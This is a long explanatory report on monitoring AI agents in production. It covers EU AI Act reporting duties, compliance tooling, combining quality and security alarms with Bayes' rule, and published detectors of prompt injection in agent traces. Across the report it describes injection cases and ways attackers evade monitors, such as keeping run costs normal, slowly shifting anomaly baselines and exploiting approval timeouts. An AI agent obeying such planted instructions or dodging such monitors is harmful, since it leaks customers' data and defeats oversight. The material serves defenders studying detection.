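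Article 72 of the Act, on post-market monitoring, requires providers to actively collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can check that it still complies (Springlex, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Engineers usually hold performance data, so a compliance officer needs information from the quality channel to carry out this duty properly.

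Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, and then to investigate and correct the problem. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
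- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Providers may submit an incomplete first report.

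An attacker could plant an instruction in a job application that makes the recruitment agent reveal other applicants' health information. If the engineers notice only longer runs and the security team finds only an unusual connection, the provider may not suspect that its agent caused the leak until someone compares the two. Separate records could therefore delay the report of the leak, and the provider might later have to explain why it took so long to link the findings.

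Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must also not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rewriting an agent's instructions, the usual response to a quality fault, could affect that evaluation.

### Compliance: the amended dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to those classified as high-risk through Annex I from 2 August 2028. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

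The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, therefore treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of certain Annex I systems. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, and a system already on the market before its postponed date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. It is unclear which systems the two articles bind in the meantime, and they may have little practical effect until December 2027.

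Guidance on the reporting duty may also be unfinished. The European Commission published a draft with a reporting template and took comments until November 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft on a page that gives the amended dates.

The regulation also changed who receives some reports. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both a high-risk agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, the provider generally reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a software firm built the agent on another company's model, the national authority generally remains responsible. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also order a company to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance, so a quality team might have to keep traces it would otherwise delete.

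### Compliance: a voluntary framework and Microsoft Purview

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, is voluntary and has no reporting deadlines or fines. Organisations that follow it govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, including by monitoring how the systems behave in production. The framework doesn't specify what a log should contain or how long to keep it, so two companies could both follow it and hold very different records of the same kind of run.

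Compliance products help organisations produce evidence for both kinds of rule. *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025) describes automated assessments of agents against the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC standards. These assess an agent's controls, so a good result does not show that any particular run was proper. The support agent could have an approved policy, complete documents and a good assessment on the day it opened the three accounts.

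Purview has an audit log for individual runs, which Microsoft says records all agent interactions for compliance reviews and investigations. Administrators can set rules for keeping and deleting the content that agents generate, since a company may need to keep records for an investigation and delete personal data that it no longer needs. Lawyers can search, preserve and export interactions as evidence, a process called eDiscovery.

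Purview can also stop an agent from opening files with certain sensitivity labels, or from sending sensitive data by email or Microsoft Teams chat. These controls work only if somebody has labelled the data or defined what counts as sensitive. The retailer keeps customer accounts in its own database, so labels on office documents would not have prevented the lookups.

Some of these functions look more like security than compliance. Purview includes indicators of risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to data or unusual activity. At the launch in November 2025, its inventory included agents from other vendors, but it assigned risk levels only to agents from three Microsoft products. A compliance officer might therefore assume that another vendor's agent is low-risk because it has no risk level.

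In Foundry, an administrator first has to activate Purview, which then receives interaction data from all applications and agents. If an agent breaks the company's policy on acceptable communication, Foundry administrators can see the violation, and Purview administrators can review the interaction and decide what to do. Security, compliance and identity staff each work in their own product's portal, but an overview page in Agent 365 combines some of the information.

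### A catalogue of blind spots

Documentation describes what a tool records, but an operator can still miss something that the tool has recorded. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogue 193 threats to multi-agent systems, including many ways that screens and approval steps hide what agents do. They wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, an organisation Nguyen founded, in response to a NIST request for information.

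To build the catalogue, the researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and prompted a language model to find threats in it. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant, inaccurate or off topic. They were still searching the literature for evidence on each threat when they published. The catalogue therefore classifies possible threats without measuring how often they occur.

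Nguyen and colleagues sort the threats by technical cause, but several clearly affect one monitoring channel more than the others. In quality monitoring, a trace viewer may fold many tool calls into one line, such as "Analyze data", and an engineer who doesn't expand the line misses the calls. When several agents take part, each agent's expanded view may contain only some of the calls, and no view contains the whole chain. A heading such as "Find customer" could hide the support agent's lookups in this way, and it would look the same whether the agent looked up one account or four.

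Ordinary errors can also hide attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which agents with too many tools chose the wrong one up to half the time, though the rate varies with the model and the tools. An engineer who sees wrong choices every day has little reason to suspect that an attacker caused one of them.

The catalogue describes attacks that alter an agent's reasoning or choice of tools but leave its final answer harmless. A guardrail that checks only the answer finds nothing wrong, as would happen in the support run. Defender is less exposed because it inspects tool calls, but the catalogue includes a harder case, in which one agent extracts the wrong customer number from a conversation and a second agent assumes the number is valid and opens the account. The second agent's log contains a permitted call with a real customer number, and the mistake is visible only in the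 first agent's conversation.

Dashboards can also make a dangerous action look routine. Some give equal prominence to reading a file, changing a database and running a system command, so an analyst watching many agents at once may miss the dangerous entry.

Approval records are the most troubling case for compliance because an auditor who finds an approval in the log may conclude that a person considered the risk, even if nobody did. An approval screen may describe a direct change to a production database as "Update customer record", so the reviewer approves a change that looks harmless. A workflow with five agents may produce five requests in a row, and tired reviewers start to approve them without reading. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit one on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and it would run before anyone returned on Monday.

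Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover the 193 threats, using a three-point scale. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, came first with 65.3%. Average scores were lowest for threats from non-determinism (1.231), where an agent may act differently on the same input, and for data leakage (1.340). If the scale runs from 1 to 3, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96 and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, so the percentages are not the share of threats covered. The scores also measure only the content of documents, so a company that follows the top-ranked framework may still monitor its agents badly.

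### The three channels side by side

The table compares the tools and rules described above. The blind spots come from Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue, and a particular product may avoid them.

| | Quality: Langfuse and Azure | Security: Defender | Compliance: AI Act logs and Purview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | A step, grouped into a trace | An alert, grouped into an incident, with agent activity beneath it | A logged event or an agent interaction |
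| Content kept | Prompts and replies, if the developer sends them unmasked | Defender inspects prompts, tool calls and responses; detailed activity records need a separate connection | The Act prescribes no fields for most systems; Purview can preserve interactions |
| Retention | The company's choice, unless the trace is also a legal log | The company's choice, with the same exception | At least six months for high-risk systems' logs once the duty applies; otherwise company policy |
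| Speed | Soon after the step, in batches | Before a tool call runs, or shortly afterwards | Mostly weeks or months later, though Purview can block some actions at once |
| Owner | Engineers and product managers | Security analysts and administrators | Compliance officers, lawyers and auditors |
| Typical blind spot | A summary line hides individual tool calls | The final answer is harmless, or each call is valid by itself | The log contains an approval, but the reviewer did not see the real action |

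An investigation can fail because teams keep records for different lengths of time, even when each team has followed its own rules. Suppose one of the three strangers asks the retailer, five months after the support run, who has opened her account. The compliance officer finds the agent's access in the audit log and asks the engineers why it happened. If the engineers delete traces after 30 days, they no longer have the trace's record of the ticket's identifier, the order of the steps and any copy of the white text. The officer can confirm that the agent opened the account but has no trace to explain why.

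## When an anomaly in one channel is evidence of an attack in another

On the day of the support run, the engineers still had its trace, but they had little reason to open it because plenty of harmless runs are just as slow and expensive. Whether such an anomaly deserves an investigation depends on how likely it is to be an attack, which depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### Why most alerts are false

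In an example with invented figures, the retailer's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and attackers plant instructions in 10 of them. The security team's detector flags 80% of attacked runs and 1% of harmless ones. The engineers' alarm for unusual cost or duration flags 50% of attacked runs and 2% of harmless ones.

Each day the security detector flags 8 attacked runs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts are for real attacks. The quality alarm flags 5 attacked runs and about 2,000 harmless ones.

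| Measure | Meaning | Security detector | Quality alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all runs that are attacks | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Detection rate | Share of attacked runs that the detector flags | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless runs that it flags | 1% | 2% |
| Precision | Share of its alerts that are true | 0.8% | 0.25% |
| Likelihood ratio | Detection rate divided by false-positive rate | 80 | 25 |

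People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge an alert. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease is as rare as the retailer's attacks, affecting 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

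Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only 1 harmless event in 100,000. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100,000, lowering its detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%. For half of the retailer's security alerts to be true, its detector could flag no more than about 1 harmless run in 12,500.

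Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Every anomaly detector he reviewed had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to the required rate. The tests are old, but they may still be relevant to the quality alarm, which is also an anomaly detector because it flags whatever is unusual rather than known attacks.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power station and factory operators suggest that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

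The absence of a security alert is not very informative either. A run picked at random is harmless with a probability of 99.99%, and knowing that it raised no security alert increases that probability only to 99.998%.

Published results often summarise a detector by its AUROC instead of its precision. Most detectors give each run a score and flag the runs above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless runs. AUROC covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attacked run scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. It does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives an example of a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision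 of 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of runs. At the retailer's base rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.04%.

A false-positive rate is also meaningless unless its unit is stated. A harmless support run consists of three model calls and three tool calls. A detector that checks each of these six steps and wrongly flags 1% of them will flag about 6% of harmless runs, if its mistakes are independent. The retailer would then have nearly 6,000 false alerts a day, instead of the 1,000 produced by a 1% rate per run. Axelsson treats ten log records as one event and acknowledges that the right unit probably differs between kinds of attack.

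### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after an alert, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability that a run is an attack divided by the probability that it is harmless. Before any alert, the retailer's odds are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

odds of an attack after the alert = odds before it × P(alert | attack) / P(alert | no attack)

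A security alert therefore raises the odds of an attack to about 80 to 10,000, a probability of 0.8%. A quality alarm raises them to 25 to 10,000, or 0.25%. The quality alarm is evidence of an attack because it makes one 25 times as likely as before, but an attack remains very unlikely.

Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, argues that the designer of a detector should publish its likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to the customer, who is in a better position to judge it. In one of his examples, a detector with a likelihood ratio of 100 goes off on the computer of a student with a slow dial-up connection. If the odds against an intrusion were 10,000 to 1 before the alarm, the alarm raises the probability of an intrusion to about 1%. The same detector then goes off on an IT employee's computer after hackers have threatened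 the department. If that computer had a one-in-three chance of being a target, the alarm raises the probability to 98%.

Information from the security team could change the meaning of a quality alarm in the same way. Suppose the team learns that somebody is planting white text in one seller's emails, and that 1 in 100 tickets quoting this seller contains it. If a ticket quoting this seller triggers a quality alarm, the chance of an attack is now about 20% instead of 0.25%. The engineers can use this higher figure only if somebody tells them about the emails.

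*Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (Valdes and Skinner, 2001) describes an early example from network security of a quality signal used in this way. A monitor that checked whether services were available adjusted the prior probabilities used by another monitor, which looked for misuse of network connections. A failed attempt to reach a service that did not seem to exist counted as more suspicious than other failures, which made certain stealthy probes much easier to detect. When a real service was down, the misuse monitor tolerated some kinds of failed access, so an outage did not cause a flood of false alarms. The retailer could likewise discount long durations while its order database is slow.

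Szolovits gives another reason to exchange likelihood ratios instead of conclusions. If the engineers report a 40% chance of an attack and the security team reports 60%, nobody can combine the two numbers properly, because each team already included its own guess about the base rate. With likelihood ratios, an analyst can account for the base rate once and then add each team's evidence.

### Combining two alarms

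An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of two alarms only if the alarms are independent among harmless runs and also among attacked runs. Within each group, a security alert must not change the probability of a quality alarm.

If the retailer's alarms meet this condition, a run that triggers both has a likelihood ratio of 80 × 25 = 2,000. The odds of an attack become 2,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 17%. An analyst who reads only these runs reviews 24 a day instead of 1,008, but only 4 of the 10 attacks trigger both alarms.

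The improvement also depends on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If 20% of the harmless runs that trigger the security alarm also trigger the quality alarm, instead of the 2% expected under independence, then 200 harmless runs trigger both alarms and precision falls to about 2%.

Alternatively, the retailer could investigate every run that triggers either alarm. This catches 9 of the 10 attacks, but the retailer also has to investigate the false alarms from both channels.

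| Rule | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alert alone | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Quality alarm alone | 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Both, if independent | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Both, with the 20% overlap | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Either, if independent | 9 | 2,980 | 0.3% |

*Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) describes the same trade-off and notes that many other rules are possible. With two detectors that either fire or stay silent, there are 16 possible rules for when to alert, and the number grows very quickly with more detectors. The best rules alert on every combination of outputs whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold, which leaves only 5 of the 16 for two detectors. If the detectors are not independent, multiplying their separate likelihood ratios gives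 the wrong answer, so the ratio has to be calculated from how often the whole combination occurs.

Counting how many detectors agree can be misleading. Gu and colleagues recorded half an hour of web traffic at Georgia Tech, added attacks to it, and ran three detectors on the result. One of them, PAYL, looks for unusual patterns of bytes. An alarm from PAYL alone deserved more attention than one raised by both of the other detectors but not by PAYL.

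Adding a detector can make alerts less reliable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble had a precision of 13% at a base rate of 1%, while one of its members alone had 57%. The ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times that member's. A retailer that sends every cost alarm to its security team could have a similar problem, because analysts would have to search for the security alerts among twice as many others.

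### Attacks that the security detector misses

These calculations assume that each alarm could catch the attack. Network security researchers have long doubted that one data source is enough. Abad, Taylor and colleagues argue that some attacks are not evident in a single log. They correlated several logs to improve detection of a computer virus and reduce false positives. In *A Multi-Sensor Model to Improve Automated Attack Detection*, Almgren, Lindqvist and Jonsson (2008) observe that most intrusion detectors nevertheless read only one source.

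The support run set off no security alert. Suppose all 10 of the day's attacks resemble it and the security detector misses all of them. A rule that requires both alarms would then miss them too.

A score based on likelihood ratios would not require both alarms, but it could still be badly wrong if the retailer tuned it on attacks that its security detector can catch. The table divides a day's runs by which alarms they trigger, assuming independence. It compares 10 attacks that the security detector catches at its usual rate with 10 that it always misses.

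| Alarms triggered | Harmless runs | Attacks of the detectable kind | Attacks of the missed kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Security only | 980 | 4 | 0 |
| Quality only | 1,980 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 97,010 | 1 | 5 |

A score tuned on the detectable attacks gives a run with only a quality alarm a 0.05% probability of being an attack. It ranks all such runs below the 980 harmless runs with only a security alert, because it treats the lack of a security alert as evidence that a run is harmless and cuts the odds to about a fifth. For attacks that the detector always misses, the lack of an alert is almost no evidence of harmlessness, and the right probability is 0.25%. To correct the score, the retailer would need examples of attacks that its security detector misses, and it probably has few.

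### Letting the quality alarm trigger an inspection

The retailer can instead use the quality alarm to decide which runs to examine more closely. When a run is unusually expensive, a program retrieves the ticket, the tool arguments and the database log, and checks whether each account the agent opened belongs to the customer who asked. Suppose this check flags 90% of the attacked runs it examines and 1% of the harmless ones.

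The quality alarm selects 5 of the 10 attacks and about 2,000 harmless runs. The inspection then flags 4.5 of those attacks on average and 20 of the harmless runs. An analyst therefore has about 25 alerts a day to read, and about 18% of them are attacks that the security detector missed.

If the retailer inspected every run instead, it would catch 9 attacks, but it would also get 1,000 false alerts and have to pay for 100,000 inspections. That is about 11,000 inspections for each attack caught, compared with about 445 when the quality alarm selects the runs. The alarm reduces the number by a factor of 25, which is its likelihood ratio. An anomaly can therefore make attacks much easier to find even when it is far too weak to justify an accusation.

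Mathematically, the two-stage rule amounts to requiring two alarms, since a run must trigger the quality alarm and then fail the inspection. This is why its precision is so much higher than that of the quality alarm alone. But a joint score uses only the existing outputs of the two channels, and for the support run the security channel detected nothing wrong. The inspection can collect new evidence by comparing the ticket with the accounts, which neither channel does by default, so it may catch attacks that the security detector misses.

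Security teams have used a second check like this for many years. Kruegel (2003), in *Announcement*, told users of the intrusion detector Snort about an extension that tests whether the target of an apparent attack has the weakness that the attack exploits. If not, the alert can be discarded or given a low priority. Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004), in *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts*, say this check should come before linking alerts, because linking alerts about failed attacks can easily produce an attack scenario that never happened. If the retailer linked 2,000 false cost alarms to whatever else happened in its database at the time, it would probably find many such scenarios.

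The retailer can put security alerts through the same inspection. For attacks that both alarms can catch, it would inspect every run that triggers either alarm, about 2,990 a day, and catch 8.1 attacks on average at a precision of about 21%. Both figures are better than if it required the two alarms to agree. This assumes that the inspection does not repeat the security detector's mistakes, which is doubtful if both look for the same suspicious phrases.

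The inspection has to be mostly automatic, because 2,005 inspections at five minutes each would take people 167 hours a day. But an automatic inspection may be less accurate than the invented figures imply. In one test by Abbasi and colleagues, a monitor that judges an agent's actions flagged 88% to 90% of hijacked runs and 3.8% to 17.3% of harmless ones, depending on the model it used. At those rates, the two-stage rule's precision would be 1.3% to 5.5%.

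### Alarms with a common cause

The two alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because one harmless event can trigger both. For example, when a customer pastes in a long email thread, the extra text uses more tokens, which can trigger the quality alarm. A longer message is also more likely to contain a phrase that looks like an instruction, which can trigger the security detector.

Bayes' rule can handle this if the analyst adjusts the likelihood ratio of the second alarm. The question becomes how much more often a quality alarm accompanies a true security alert than a false one:

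P(quality alarm | security alert, attack) / P(quality alarm | security alert, no attack)

If the alarms are independent, this ratio is 50% / 2% = 25. With the 20% overlap, it is 50% / 20% = 2.5, so the quality alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.5 instead of 25. If half of the false security alerts also triggered the quality alarm, the ratio would be 1 and the quality alarm would not change the odds.

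The retailer can measure this overlap without knowing which runs are attacks, because almost all runs are harmless. About 1,008 runs have a security alert each day. If the two kinds of alarm are independent, roughly 24 of those runs should also have a quality alarm, so a count of 200 would show that they are not independent. One day of traffic is enough for this test, provided the retailer can match the security and quality records.

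Dependence between the two alarms is harder to measure among attacks, since this requires many known or planted attacks. A careful attacker may avoid both alarms. If every attack that the security detector misses also has normal cost and duration, investigating runs with either alarm catches 8 attacks instead of 9.

The two-stage rule has the same weakness. Long email threads may trigger the quality alarm and also cause errors in the inspection. If the inspection wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs it receives instead of 1%, it produces 100 false alerts a day and precision falls from 18% to about 4%.

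This also assumes that the two alarms refer to the same run. If the retailer's runs last 6 seconds and are spread evenly over the day, about seven are in progress at any moment. If a database log records only a service account and a time, a security alert from it could belong to any of the seven. If the retailer accepts a quality alarm on any of them as a match, the quality channel will appear to support about 130 false security alerts a day instead of 20.

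Valdes and Skinner designed their system for imperfect matches of this kind. It compares two alerts on each feature they share, such as the source, the target and the time, and gives each feature a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then calculates a weighted average:

overall similarity = Σ(E × s) / ΣE

The weight E expresses how strongly the feature should match if the alerts are related. For example, attackers often forge the source address in some kinds of attack, so the address gets a low weight for those attacks. An operator can also set a minimum for any feature, and the system rejects a match that falls below it. The retailer would have to choose its weights carefully, because every support run uses the same service account, so even a perfect match on that account is no evidence that two alerts are related.

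### Baselines that change

The quality alarm's 2% false-positive rate depends on the cost of a normal run. A new model, longer instructions or a holiday sale can change that cost overnight, and most of the unusual bills have ordinary causes like these. If the rate rises to 10%, the retailer has to inspect 10,000 harmless runs a day, and the two-stage rule's precision falls to about 4%. Detectors that rely on familiar tools can fail in the same way. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools one detector knew, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

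*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* describes security monitors that model an industrial plant's sensor readings over time and treat departures from the model as possible signs of false commands or false readings. This is close to using a quality signal to detect an attack. But a plant has a steadier baseline than an AI agent, because the level of water in a tank follows physical laws, while the number of tokens a support agent uses can change with every release.

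The retailer could keep recalculating what is normal, but an attacker may then influence the result. Axelsson, and Valdes and Skinner in *Adaptive, Model-based Monitoring for Cyber Attack Detection*, warn that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity. An attacker could begin with a few tickets that cause one extra lookup and gradually add more. If the alarm compares each run with the previous month, three extra lookups may eventually look normal. Comparing each month with a fixed set of trusted runs would reveal the change, but the engineers would have to replace that set whenever they changed the agent.

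### Attackers who leave quality unchanged

When an attack leaves cost, duration and correctness unchanged, as in the earlier variation where the agent looks up the wrong order, the quality alarm's likelihood ratio is 1.

If half of the retailer's 10 attackers worked this way, the quality alarm would select an average of 2.6 attacks a day instead of 5, and the inspection would flag 2.3 of them. The share of attackers who do this could grow over time, since an attacker who knows about the alarm has a strong reason to keep runs short. But an agent that can open only one record per run needs many more runs to steal the same amount of data.

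Against these quiet attacks, the quality alarm is no better than inspecting a random 2% of runs. If the retailer records the order numbers, the chance of catching any one attack is 2% × 90%, or 1.8%. Over 100 such attacks, the chance of catching at least one is about 84%, if the outcomes are independent.

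## Experiments on detecting attacks from agent telemetry

The retailer's detection and false-positive rates are hypothetical, but researchers have measured real ones. They planted attacks in test runs, then trained programs to distinguish those runs from harmless ones. The results depend heavily on whether a program can read the content of each step or only its metadata.

### Metadata and content from the same sessions

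*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares the two on agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, where a session is all the tool calls an agent makes for one task. In 82% of the attacked sessions, the attacker altered both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. In the rest, the attacker altered only one.

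Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one point for each tool call. Links join consecutive calls. Another link joins two calls when the beginning of the earlier call's result reappears in the later call's arguments. In the support run, such a link could connect the ticket to a lookup. But the method skips results longer than 1,000 characters, so a ticket with a long pasted email would produce no such link.

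In the metadata version, each point holds the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments, which can be used to find only exact matches. In the content version, each point holds embeddings of the arguments and the response. Each embedding is a list of 384 numbers that a small language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Graph neural networks (models that combine information from linked points) had an AUROC of about 0.64 with metadata. The three that Zavrak tested reached 0.89 to 0.92 with content, but a network that ignored the links reached 0.90, so the graph added little. The best detectors were tree ensembles, which are simpler than these networks and combine the predictions of many decision trees. Zavrak gave them the average and the maximum of the embeddings in each session, and one of them, XGBoost, reached 0.975.

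An AUROC of 0.64 helps little in choosing which sessions to inspect. If the scores of attacked and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 2% of harmless sessions catches only about 6% of attacked ones. The retailer's hypothetical quality alarm caught 50% at the same false-positive rate.

However, this is weak evidence about quality monitoring, because Zavrak's metadata don't include duration, token counts, cost or errors. The networks also pool a session's calls into averages and maxima, so they have no direct count of the calls, and three extra lookups might barely change these values. Zavrak reports tree-ensemble results only for content, so a better model might get more out of the same metadata.

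Detection also depends on the type of attack. Most attacks in RAS-Eval changed the text going into or coming out of a tool, not which tools the agent called. Zavrak argues that no model could detect these attacks from metadata. The same is true of the variation on the support run in which the agent looks up the wrong order.

Analyzing content did not solve that case either. When the attacker altered only a tool's arguments, one of the content detectors caught the attack in 21 of 57 test sessions (37%), compared with 87% when the attacker altered both arguments and results. Replacing a single file path or order number changes the embedding very little. The retailer would probably do better with a simple rule that checks whether the order belongs to the customer.

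A content detector also needs access to tool arguments and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt injection leaves traces of the same activity inside the model that appears when a request breaks the agent's policy. This connects compliance to security, but only someone with access to the model's internals can measure it.

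### The sequence of steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) looks for attacks in the sequence of tool calls. It builds its rules from normal runs, so it needs no examples of attacks. It uses the log of a gateway that all tool calls pass through. The log contains each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls.

TraceAegis sorts tools into levels by the order in which normal runs call them. Tools that can come in either order share a level. It then cuts each run into short chains that lead from one level to the next, and a language model summarises similar chains as a rule. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, a rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

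TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. It first flags the run if any of its chains is unfamiliar. If all are familiar, it checks whether the run meets the rules' conditions. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check and should fail the second. If the retailer's agent normally opens no accounts, the support run would fail the first check. The wrong-order variation would pass the first check and would fail the second only if a rule compared the order number with the ticket.

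To test the system, Liu and colleagues built one agent for a clinic and another for purchasing at a car manufacturer. For each agent they produced 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with details that did not fit.

The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. TraceAegis's best F1 scores were 0.965 on the clinic and 0.936 on purchasing, each with a different language model. With the weakest model, the scores were 0.814 and 0.739. The same language models without TraceAegis scored between 0.666 and 0.865 on the clinic and between 0.512 and 0.846 on purchasing.

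Detecting the abnormal traces with familiar sequences again required reading the content, and the best clinic version caught 148 of 150. The number of tool calls, which is metadata that a quality dashboard can easily display, might also have helped separate some abnormal traces from normal ones. Normal clinic traces averaged 4.7 tool calls, abnormal traces with unfamiliar sequences averaged 3.4, and those with familiar sequences averaged 6.6. All the baselines in the main comparison were language models, so it is unclear how well a count would have done.

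An alert from TraceAegis also doesn't necessarily mean there was an attack. Liu and colleagues count a run as abnormal even if a tool returns an implausible result by mistake, such as a psychiatry referral for a patient with a cough. Someone still has to find out whether a fault or an attacker caused the alert.

In a test on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 planted abnormal sequences. In one case, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. An engineer who saw only the incomplete report would probably treat it as a quality problem rather than an attack.

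Faults can be easy to detect from metadata. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied failures that produce no clear error signal, using a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They extracted 16 features from each OpenTelemetry trace, including token counts, durations and the number of steps. XGBoost classified 98% of the stock market traces and 95% of the writing traces correctly. A method trained only on normal traces classified 96% and 90% correctly.

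These figures are much better than Zavrak's result for metadata, partly because of the labels. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if the agent took an unexpected route, if the trace recorded an error, or if the agent called any tool or other agent more than once. Repeated calls also increase the number of steps, so the features partly reflect the labelling rule. The counts of tools and steps were among the most useful features, while total duration was less useful.

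The support run would count as an anomaly under these rules because it calls `get_account` three times. A harmless run that looked up two orders for a customer who had asked about both would also count as an anomaly.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock market traces in the test. Pathak and colleagues found that the hardest anomalies to detect were traces with short, slightly wrong routes but ordinary durations and step counts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) says that omissions are also hard to detect because they barely change the shape of a run.

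Quality scores may not help much with such runs. The same paper cites a study that tested five language models as judges, with five ways of prompting them, on runs that falsely appeared successful. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65. The support run would be even harder for a judge to flag because its answer was correct.

### What the detectors learned

A detector can do well in a test by learning something other than the attack. Zavrak found an example by splitting the RAS-Eval sessions in two ways. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training data and the test data, while a task-disjoint split keeps all of a task's sessions in one or the other.

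| Data | AUROC, random division | AUROC, task-disjoint division |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random division, the detector can identify a task from its tools and predict the label from earlier sessions of that task. This raised the AUROC for metadata by 26 points. A researcher who used only the random division would have concluded that metadata work almost as well as content.

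The retailer's agent handles the same kinds of ticket every day, so it is reasonable for its detector to use what those tickets look like. But a detector that has only learned which tasks attackers chose last month will be useless when they choose different ones.

The results of Pathak and colleagues may have a similar weakness. They ran 525 questions through the stock market assistant with three system prompts and three models, which should give 4,725 traces. (They report 4,275, but their counts of normal and anomalous traces also add up to 4,725.) They divided the traces into training, validation and test sets, but mention no rule for keeping all nine traces of a question in the same set. The detector may therefore have been tested on questions that were also in its training data.

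Another possible shortcut in RAS-Eval is the model behind the agent. The harmless sessions came from eight models, but all the attacked ones came from one, glm-4-flash. To test for this shortcut, Zavrak trained a classifier to pick out the harmless glm-4-flash sessions by their metadata. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, so the metadata don't seem to reveal the model.

Zavrak acknowledges that this check doesn't cover content. The model writes the tool arguments, so a content detector might partly recognise the style of glm-4-flash. A fairer test would use this model for both attack and harmless sessions, but RAS-Eval has too few harmless sessions from it. The real advantage of content over metadata may therefore be smaller than measured.

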